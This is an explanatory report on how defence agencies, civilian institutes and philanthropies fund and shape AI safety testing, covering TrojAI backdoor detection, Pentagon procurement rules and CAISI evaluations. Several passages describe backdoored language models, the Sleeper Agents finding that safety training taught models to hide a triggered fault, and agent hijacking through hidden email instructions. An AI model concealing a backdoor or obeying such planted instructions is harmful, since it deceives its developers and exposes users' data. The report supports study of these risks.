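A team led by Purdue University avoided part of the problem by searching for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, the beginning of the planted reply makes the rest unusually likely to follow, even without the trigger. The team's program, BAIT, tries possible openings and looks for replies that the model completes with suspiciously high probability. On 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for five older methods that the team adapted. BAIT needs a fixed reply to find, so it seems less suited to a backdoor that makes a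 model write subtly faulty code.

In the April 2024 round, four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. The test had only 12 models, but these scores were probably not luck. If six of the models had backdoors, a random ordering would rank all six above the clean ones about once in 924 tries.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute then tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. NIST had left these models out of the official test, which required triggers to work more than 95% of the time. An attacker might still be satisfied with a less reliable backdoor if thousands of people use the model and the attack needs to work only occasionally. The detectors' results on the 12 models varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing.

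Detectors do not always miss weak backdoors. When the same researchers repeated the exercise with an earlier round on question-answering models, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and think that their size and the subtlety of newer attacks have made traditional detection methods obsolete, though anyone who saw only the leaderboard in 2024 could have concluded that the programme had solved the problem for language models.

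### What did TrojAI change?

The problem predates IARPA's work on it. BadNets described the first well-known backdoor attack on image classifiers in 2017. Neural Cleanse, presented in 2019, reconstructed triggers from a finished model, which is the idea behind TrojAI's more successful family of detectors. When the Army Research Office asked for proposals, it acknowledged this sort of work but thought that it coped badly with triggers that could appear anywhere in a picture, at any angle and in poor light.

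TrojAI's clearest contribution was a very large supply of models already known to be either trojaned or clean. NIST's testers estimated that training even a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours on an expensive chip, so training the 1,200 models in the first main round would have taken 8 to 16 months on a single chip. Few university groups could have paid for this themselves, and even fewer would have given the models away.

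Other researchers studied different problems during the same years. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, for which they trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and in some cases it taught the models to recognise the cue better and so hide the fault. *Sleeper Agents* was about developers who could not trust their own safety training, rather than the untrusted suppliers that TrojAI was concerned with. Other researchers studied how attackers could tamper with training data collected from the web, or with the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots.

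These examples count against the idea that TrojAI drew the field away from studying training data by leaving training data out of scope. Reese and colleagues themselves recommend that organisations check where their data comes from as well as test the finished model. But their survey covers only a sample of the literature, and it does not show who paid for each study or how much work there would have been without the programme.

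The contest's format may have had more effect on the research done within it. Because the sponsors wanted fully automatic detectors, no team could score points by helping a human inspector understand a model. Some teams studied how to do so anyway. At the end of the contest, Reese and colleagues listed such research among the field's remaining needs, along with work on audio, reasoning models, AI agents and language models with more than about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The sponsors had suggested in 2019 that later rounds might cover audio, but none did.

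TrojAI also had less influence on outsiders than its sponsors wanted. Reese and colleagues write that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved". They do not explain why, but one likely reason is that entering took a lot of work, since a team had to turn its research code into a program that would run by itself on NIST's machines. Unpaid entrants to the speech contests, such as AT&T, were already building speech recognisers and could test them on the shared task, but few companies already had a backdoor detector to enter.

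Researchers could also use the data without entering the contest. In *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, Reese told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI's data had become a standard in research on this kind of attack. The programme's own teams had produced more than 150 publications, which shows that the funding led to research but not that anyone else used it. His example of outside use was the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which took no part in TrojAI but used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI systems that learn by trial and error. This is a real case of outside use, but one example from the programme's manager is weak evidence that the data had become a standard.

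NIST later published 28,235 models that were not in any official set. Some were spares and others had failed the entry requirements. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* listing warns users not to treat them as high quality. They may still be useful, since the Carnegie Mellon researchers found the weakness in the perfect detectors by testing them on rejected models.

It is less clear whether backdoors deserved this much attention. Reese and colleagues ran their detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. They know of malicious files disguised as models, but hidden triggers have so far appeared mostly in laboratory demonstrations. A sponsor that ranked AI risks by the harm they were already doing would probably have funded other work. An intelligence agency has reason to prepare earlier, because its opponents include governments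 patient enough to plant a backdoor and wait, and a successful backdoor might go unnoticed for years.

Reese and colleagues thought TrojAI was ending too soon, though they expected other IARPA and DARPA programmes to continue the work. Reese also hoped that some organisation would become an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, like the American company that tests and certifies electrical goods, and that the government would use such tests when buying AI.

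### GARD, a programme built around tools

In 2019 DARPA started a related programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which dealt mainly with attacks on systems in use. For example, an attacker might alter a stop sign so that any ordinary vision system misreads it, without tampering with the model. DARPA (2019) complained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance, and it meant GARD to produce defences against broad categories of attack.

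A defence that works against one known attack can score very well on a test that uses only that attack. DARPA therefore wanted tests built around realistic scenarios. Contractors built Armory, a testing platform that lets researchers repeat an evaluation under controlled conditions. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), Armory used a toolbox of attacks that included fooling a model, copying it and working out facts about its training data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, supplied data and scenarios. Another dataset, APRICOT, contains real-world examples of printed patches that confuse vision systems.

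DARPA released these tools to the public in December 2021, about halfway through the programme (DARPA, 2021). The programme's manager said they were meant to help researchers understand how well their defences really worked and avoid common mistakes in testing them. Releasing tools is a more modest way for a sponsor to influence a field than running a leaderboard. Researchers could run the tests on their own computers and choose which attacks to study, without sending their software to a government agency. But they would still find it easiest to study the attacks and scenarios that DARPA had paid somebody to build.

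GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 budget year. According to DefenseScoop (2024), DARPA had by then given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the armed forces adopt AI. In March 2025 DARPA presented possible contractors with a successor of sorts, a programme on the security of AI systems used in combat (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*).

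## What do defence and security bodies ask safety tests to measure now?

TrojAI and GARD were research programmes, but the Defense Department is now also a very large buyer of AI. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a plan to give about three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models. Officials therefore want tests that help them decide what to buy. Vendors already have to follow some of the resulting rules, but several of the tests are still only planned.

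### Objectivity as a condition of purchase

In an AI strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). His reason was that ideological "tuning", which he linked to diversity programmes, stops models from giving truthful answers.

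Most of the memo is about speed. Another main criterion is whether a vendor can deliver its newest model within 30 days of public release. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Future funding for AI projects will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect the mission. If Holmström and Milgrom are right about how people respond to rewards, this will draw effort away from anything those metrics don't measure, such as rare failures.

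The 90 days ran out on 9 April. The office does not appear to have published any objectivity benchmarks since, though it may have some for internal use. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office still listed objectivity as a main purchasing criterion in *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 October. A staff shortage may be part of the problem. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

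The department's buyers must also follow a civilian rule, memorandum M-26-04, which White House budget director Russell Vought issued in December 2025. Under the memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), new federal contracts for large language models must require compliance with two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should put accuracy first and admit when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

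The rule requires vendors to hand over their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, and user guides, and to give users a way to report bad answers. It does not require any particular score. An agency that wants more can ask for the results of bias tests, details of safety filters, or a list of changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the rule to them where feasible. The rule expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

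The Pentagon has begun to build the budget office's rule into defence purchases. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance dated 20 October 2026 that gives purchasing staff templates for requesting documents from vendors and for writing the two principles into contracts. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of what it is buying. So nine months after Hegseth ordered a benchmark, the Pentagon was still checking objectivity largely through vendor documents and contract terms.

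### Can anyone score objectivity?

Vought mentions one possible method, using pairs of prompts on political subjects. Suppose testers write 100 pairs, each asking for a speech in favour of a policy and a speech against it. A chatbot that writes 95 of the speeches for one side and 75 for the other has a gap of 20 points. But a chatbot that refuses to write any speeches has no gap, and neither does one that writes them all but fills them with invented figures. The testers would also need to score helpfulness and accuracy, and decide how much each should count.

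The two principles can also conflict. Where the evidence clearly favours one party's position, a truthful model will look partisan, and taking a middle position to avoid this would make its answer wrong.

A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that the military needs factually accurate AI, but said objectivity is much harder to define and measure than Hegseth's order suggests. The critic asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends which targets to attack first. Civil liberties groups object to the civilian rule for a similar reason. In August 2026, EPIC and three other groups urged the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to drop the "ill-defined" principles from its draft contract terms (EPIC, 2026).

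These objections are convincing for questions without a settled answer. But military staff also ask chatbots many questions about regulations, history or engineering that do have settled answers, and a good test of accuracy on those would be useful to any buyer. Even a good objectivity score would not show whether a model helps people make weapons, leaks secrets or exceeds its instructions.

### Refusals and control

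Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, so that a company's usage policy would not limit what the military could lawfully do. Holland & Knight point out that this creates tension with the safety guardrails common in commercial products.

The conflict also affects how we read safety tests, because many tests of misuse count refusals as successes. If someone asks how a nerve agent would spread through a building, a public chatbot should probably refuse, but an army unit planning how to protect the people inside needs an answer. The law firm suggests that companies may have to develop separate products for the military. If they do, we will learn little about the military version from a safety test of the public one, so somebody will have to test both.

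The first draft from the General Services Administration, a civilian buyer, would have required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", but EPIC notes that the agency removed this requirement from the revised version.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) requires them to make sure that the AI they adopt has four properties:

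- Reliability: it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use.
- Steerability: people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability: people can monitor what it does and correct it.

The agencies already have to meet these duties, but the standard tests for checking them were still only planned when Trump signed the memorandum. He gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit testing methods to the White House for review before publication "where appropriate". He also called for an AI test range and told agencies to prioritise research on the four properties.

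Much of this research could help the public. A company that lets an AI agent manage its accounts also needs ways to monitor and stop the agent. Researchers who worry about people losing control of advanced AI need the same abilities. The definition of steerability is unusually ambitious because it covers a system's internal behaviour as well as its output. A test that measured this well would be valuable to almost everyone in AI safety.

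But measuring steerability does not show whether the objectives are good. A system that obeyed an unlawful order to track protesters could score perfectly. The memorandum addresses this problem through law, by forbidding censorship and unlawful surveillance and holding commanders responsible. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights as "lip service". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable, but argues that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it and that Congress should set the limits.

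The memorandum also forbids arrangements that would let a company disable a system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to prevent a supplier from switching off a system during a battle. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), another law firm's guide, reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. One drawback is that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault may not be able to shut the system down, so the government's own monitoring has to be good enough to catch it.

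Some senators want the Pentagon to check AI models more after buying them. A bill from October, which is not law, would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### One test rig for every vendor

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness". This is software that connects to an AI system, gives it tasks, records what it does and scores the results. The agencies also want their own benchmarks to run on it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) calls the project MYSTIC DEPOT and says that proposals were due by 24 March. The agencies do not appear to have announced a winner.

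Officials want a single test harness mainly because new models come out faster than they can assess them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit wants to test each new model as it appears, against benchmarks for particular missions. A single harness would also let officials compare vendors on the same tasks, which they cannot do if each vendor reports the scores that favour it.

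The agencies want the harness to work on public, secret and top secret systems, to attack models automatically with hostile prompts, and to simulate bad conditions such as a failing network. *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the benchmarks must resist gaming and that bidders must show how to break a mission into tasks that can be scored. These requirements are sensible and resemble what NIST and DARPA learned to ask for in the speech contests. The main difference is that the agencies now aim to choose products, so vendors have less reason to explain their methods to one another.

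The most promising part compares people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. Suppose 100 satellite photographs each contain a hidden missile launcher. Analysts find 70, the AI system finds 85, and analysts using the system find 80. An ordinary benchmark would measure only the system's 85. The comparison shows that the system helps the analysts, but that they are probably overruling it on some photographs where it is right. Hospitals and courts need the same kind of test, because a person usually makes the final decision there too.

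A benchmark built around a mission can miss harm to people who aren't part of that mission. If it counts only the launchers found, a system that also marks 40 school buses as launchers gets the same score as one that finds the same launchers without false alarms. The agencies could penalise false alarms, and may well do so, since they asked for realistic scoring. But outsiders couldn't check this if the benchmark were secret.

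### Bias in military medicine

The Pentagon has already run at least one test for an everyday harm. Its AI office and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, asked more than 200 clinicians and health analysts to look for faults in three popular language models. The models summarised doctors' notes and answered medical questions as chatbots. Participants invented their cases to protect patients' privacy. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'* (2025), they reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to demographics.

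This was red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, so we cannot tell from the total how often the models go wrong. The total comes to about four findings per participant. That would be one finding in every five conversations if each person had 20, but one in 50 if each had 200. Some findings may also have been duplicates or false alarms. The department did not name the models, which makes the results much less useful to anyone choosing between them.

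The test still looked for differences in the quality of advice between groups of patients, which an average score can hide. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients are men, and a chatbot gives good advice to 95% of the men but only 80% of the women. Its overall score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%, which looks fine. The military has a practical reason to care about this because it runs its own health system and has to treat everybody in it. Civilian hospitals have the same need, so they could use a test like this with little change.

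Officials said the exercise would produce benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and a playbook for running similar tests elsewhere in the department. Hegseth's memo came a year later. His attack on diversity programmes could discourage this kind of work, but it doesn't have to, because a chatbot that gives women worse medical advice is inaccurate.

### DARPA's research

DARPA is still paying for research on whether people can rely on AI. Its programme on battlefield AI, SABER, aims to build a red team that attacks military systems under realistic conditions, for example by poisoning their training data or altering what their sensors detect. Like GARD, SABER focuses on deliberate attacks, but it emphasises whole systems in use more than the model on its own. It is more likely to find faults that an enemy could exploit than harm that occurs when nobody is attacking.

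Another DARPA programme, AI Quantified, is more basic research. Its researchers are looking for mathematical ways to predict and guarantee what an AI system can do, instead of inferring this from scores on a few tests. If they succeed, the benefit would extend far beyond the military, because anyone who uses a benchmark has to infer from the test questions how a system will handle later ones. Both programmes are research, so neither sets a standard that vendors have to meet.

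### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI, the civilian centre within NIST, to study leading Chinese models. CAISI's best-known evaluation, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

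The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI presented the American model's hacking skill as a strength, though it would be a warning sign in a safety evaluation. The comparison helps officials judge which country is ahead, but it doesn't show which model is safer to release.

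CAISI also tested for agent hijacking. For example, an AI assistant asked to summarise your email has been hijacked if it follows instructions hidden in one message to send your passwords to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on the leading American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals), that model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

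These tests serve the public as well as the government, because anyone who lets an AI agent read their email faces the same danger. CAISI has kept working on the problem, which NIST describes as one of the centre's main areas of work. In a later assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, NIST says testers chose from 31 publicly known attacks and tried to make the model do four harmful tasks through emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination, they found the most effective attack on one set of examples and then measured its success on another. This is closer to real life than an average over all 31 attacks, since a criminal will reuse whatever works.

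### Whose propaganda counts?

CAISI scored the DeepSeek models on agreement with Chinese state narratives. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI used a set of "politically sensitive questions" and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek's V3.1 model, against 2% to 3% for the American models.

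CAISI later named this metric the "CCP alignment score". It is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so we can't compare these scores with the earlier ones. Testing in several languages was a good decision, because an English-only test would have missed most of the problem.

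The metric covers only Chinese government propaganda, so a model that repeated Russian or American official falsehoods could still get a perfect score. This narrow focus fits CAISI's task, which is to assess foreign influence through the AI systems of America's adversaries. The result is good evidence of Chinese state influence on these models, but it doesn't show that American models are more truthful in general. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* points out that the comparison left out xAI's Grok, an American model with a record of producing misinformation.

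CAISI is not neutral either. NIST says CAISI's duties include working to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". We should therefore check whether CAISI also reports results that favour Chinese companies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found that the model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, but judged it to be about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

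That evaluation covered ability and cost, and included no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or propaganda. Its main result was a combined score for each model, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance. The score gives hacking the same weight as mathematics. A buyer may want a single number, but someone worried about cyberattacks would need the hacking result separately.

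### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

Britain's institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its early plans included studying bias and other effects on society. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

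Kyle argued that a sharper focus would protect people from those who would use AI against them, and said the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that removing bias from its scope could leave a range of harms unaddressed.

Kyle is partly right to claim continuity, since the institute still works on alignment and on how AI influences people's views. A security remit also doesn't have to be a military one, because it can include fraud and child abuse, which harm ordinary people. The clearest loss is testing for bias. Other government programmes cover bias, but the institute has early access to leading models. A council that wants to know whether a new model would treat benefit claimants fairly will need another organisation to test it.

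## Does defence money outweigh the other funders of safety evaluation?

Defence agencies are probably not the biggest funders of AI safety evaluation. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and security in 2026, about 100 times CAISI's annual budget. AI companies also test their own models and decide which outsiders may test them before release. Defence money matters more in some subjects, such as backdoors, and the Pentagon can use its contracts to influence tests it doesn't pay for directly.

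### The 2% figure

By one count, defence looks like a very small part of AI benchmarking. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, searched arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, for benchmarking studies on large language models. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* reports that these studies grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and that only about 2% of the total were defence-related.

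CSIS calls this a "simple search" and gives neither the search terms nor a definition of "defense-related", but it says that most of the defence benchmarks dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. So the count is based on subject, which is weak evidence of who paid. DARPA's contest on airline flights would probably not have counted, since nothing about it looks military. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists grants to test whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks or help to cause large-scale harm. Those tests probably would count, though the money came from AI developers and philanthropies.

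The 2% is also a share of all language-model benchmarking, much of which has nothing to do with safety. Two per cent of 8,208 studies is about 160. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. The two searches used different methods, so we can't divide one number by the other, but defence-related work could be a tiny part of all benchmarking and still a large part of safety testing.

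### Are there too few defence benchmarks?

CSIS made the count to argue that the Pentagon needs more benchmarks. Popular benchmarks use fixed questions with known answers, while military staff have incomplete information and face an enemy who is trying to deceive them. CSIS wants to know whether a model follows the law of armed conflict, spots deception or tends to escalate a crisis. It has already built one benchmark from real international crises.

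*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, makes a similar case, criticizing the Defense Department for having no standard, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety. It proposes adding $10 million to a $10 million budget for testing and research, creating a central collection of benchmarks, and testing models before awarding contracts. It also recommends testing how people and AI work together, citing a DARPA air combat project in which test pilots often overrode an AI system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

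CSIS has an interest here, since it proposes to lead the building of the new benchmarks, but its case is still good. Somebody should test a model for military planning before officers rely on it, and civilian funders have little reason to pay for that. The complaint also counts against the idea that the Pentagon has been funding large numbers of its own tests. However, it concerns only tests of military uses, and defence agencies may have funded other kinds more generously.

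*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a civilian catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, argues instead that the problem is fragmentation, not scarcity. New benchmarks have appeared faster than researchers have agreed on what the metrics mean, how to maintain the tests or how to choose between them. A burst of defence funding could make this worse, although the memo's proposed central collection might help.

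### What the funders spend

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much 13 funders, nearly all of them philanthropic, give to AI safety. Their expected donations for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure, though some money appears under more than one funder. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone.

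The table sets these sums beside the latest ones for other sponsors.

| Funder | Kind of sponsor | Latest sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' own testing | company | not known | |
| NVIDIA | company | $250 million over five years | computing for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents |
| Coefficient Giving | philanthropy | over $1 billion expected in 2026 | technical AI safety, security and training people for the field |
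| OpenAI Foundation | philanthropy with a large stake in OpenAI | about $250 million expected in 2026 | AI safety, as estimated by Manifund |
| AI Safety Fund | companies and philanthropies | over $10 million since 2023 | research grants, many of them for tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | civilian government | £66 million a year | the whole institute |
| CAISI | civilian government | $10 million a year | the whole centre |
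| AI Forge | DARPA and the civilian National Science Foundation | awards of about $1.5 million over one year | university research; programme total not known |
| Defense Department testing | defence | $10 million | the testing and research budget cited by the Federation of American Scientists |
| DARPA | defence | $4.3 billion in 2026 | all its research |
| IARPA | intelligence | not known | |

Hardly any of these sums are for evaluation alone, so the table can't rank the funders exactly. Coefficient Giving's total includes courses and career grants as well as research. A large share of its technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations, but that share may have changed as the total grew. If it spent a tenth of its 2026 money on evaluation, that would be $100 million, which DARPA could match with 2.3% of its budget.

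The table omits company spending on testing and IARPA's spending on TrojAI, which could also change the comparison. Companies probably spend a great deal on testing, because they have large staffs and release models often. IARPA's spending would show how much an intelligence agency was willing to pay for tests of a single problem. Judging by the available sums, civilian funders seem to provide much more money than defence funders for AI safety as a whole, but this is less certain for evaluation.

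Budgets also understate the influence of a large customer. If the Pentagon requires a test before it buys a model, the vendor may pay for the test, and the cost is then not recorded as defence spending. Philanthropies lack this power because they have no contract to withhold.

Research often can't be attributed to one kind of sponsor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, acknowledges support for its researchers from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, several philanthropies and civilian government agencies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to the safety research group from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. According to Manifund, AI companies and philanthropies also back a fund of more than £27 million at Britain's AI Security Institute.

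AI Forge combines military and civilian money and aims. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a programme run with the National Science Foundation and in close collaboration with CAISI. It covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (limiting what a model can do) and resistance to attack. DARPA (2026) says it will avoid duplicating commercial work by choosing research "unique to national security needs". Yet philanthropies fund interpretability too, and civilian users need models they can understand and control. DARPA also hopes the programme will encourage leading AI companies to invest in these subjects, so a small defence grant could eventually influence much larger private spending.

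### Companies choose the tests and the testers

A sponsor can pay for a public benchmark without changing what companies test. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their companies based decisions on internal methods, such as red-teaming, user logs and complaints, rather than on published benchmarks. One developer had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any company used it. Another thought companies often published safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign".

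Five interviews can't show how common this is. The participants worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, and companies may treat published tests of hacking or weapons knowledge differently. But if what the participants describe is widespread, it limits every outside sponsor, including the Pentagon when it pays for research instead of buying products.

Commercial pressure can affect which harms companies look for. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One company developer said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others said that concern for their reputation leads companies to pay close attention to toxic output and less to bias. The first developer added that bias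 was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate led the company to downplay it.

Investors may strengthen these incentives. Dave and colleagues assume in their simulation that money flows towards AI companies with high benchmark scores, which gives the companies more reason to raise those scores.

Companies also influence outside tests by controlling access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Evaluators who want to test the next model have a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if a philanthropy pays their salaries and no contract limits what they publish.

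Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that tighter security at AI companies would further restrict third-party evaluators' access to models. An evaluator who can only send messages to a model can still test it for biased answers, but can't inspect its internal workings or find out how it behaved before the company added safeguards.

### Philanthropies fund the risks they worry about

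The largest philanthropies in this field concentrate on catastrophic risks. According to Manifund, Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's programme for new AI safety organisations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives most of its grants to reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. A researcher who wants to test whether a chatbot treats disabled benefit claimants fairly would have trouble getting money from either.

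Other philanthropies have somewhat different interests. The OpenAI Foundation includes AI's effects on young people in its safety work, and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin supports research on AI's gradual effects on human development. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, funds work on cooperation between AI systems and on their welfare. But the money isn't spread evenly across these interests, because Coefficient Giving alone accounts for about 70% of the 2025 donations in Manifund's table and more than half of those expected for 2026.

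Some of these funders also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He contributes to a third funder, Lightcone Commons, as well. The three organisations use different people to judge proposals, so they may make different choices, but all three would have less to give if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety.

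As a funder, Coefficient Giving is AI safety's closest equivalent to the Navy in American oceanography. AI safety researchers have more alternatives than the oceanographers did, since they can apply to governments and other philanthropies or work for AI companies. It is also hard to show that Coefficient Giving has displaced better work. Tests of whether AI systems deceive their developers or escape human control have little obvious commercial use, and there might have been far fewer of them without philanthropic money.

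Philanthropic funders can have financial conflicts of interest too. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it could lose money if a grantee found a serious fault in the company's models. It had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 2026, so it is hard to tell whether it funds such work. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI companies, but said in October 2026 that by default it would donate the shares to a malaria charity to keep its policy grants independent. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

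### What the tests cover

Surveys of safety tests give very different answers depending on what they count. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted individual benchmark questions by the four main risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The results were:

| Risk | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.7% |
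| Hacking | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |

This is almost the reverse of what the big philanthropies and security agencies say they care about most. But the 88.2% consists almost entirely of questions about bias and about hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Hallucination isn't manipulation, so the survey doesn't show that researchers have manipulation well covered. Counting questions also favours tests that are easy to build and run. A benchmark can ask 10,000 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, while a single hacking exercise may take an AI agent hours and require a specially built network.

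Outside evaluators with privileged access have different priorities. Brundage and colleagues say these evaluators concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and on deception by the models themselves. In January 2026 the researchers estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the most advanced AI. Very little of this testing covered Chinese systems, and the researchers knew of no explicit outside assessment of an AI company's safety culture.

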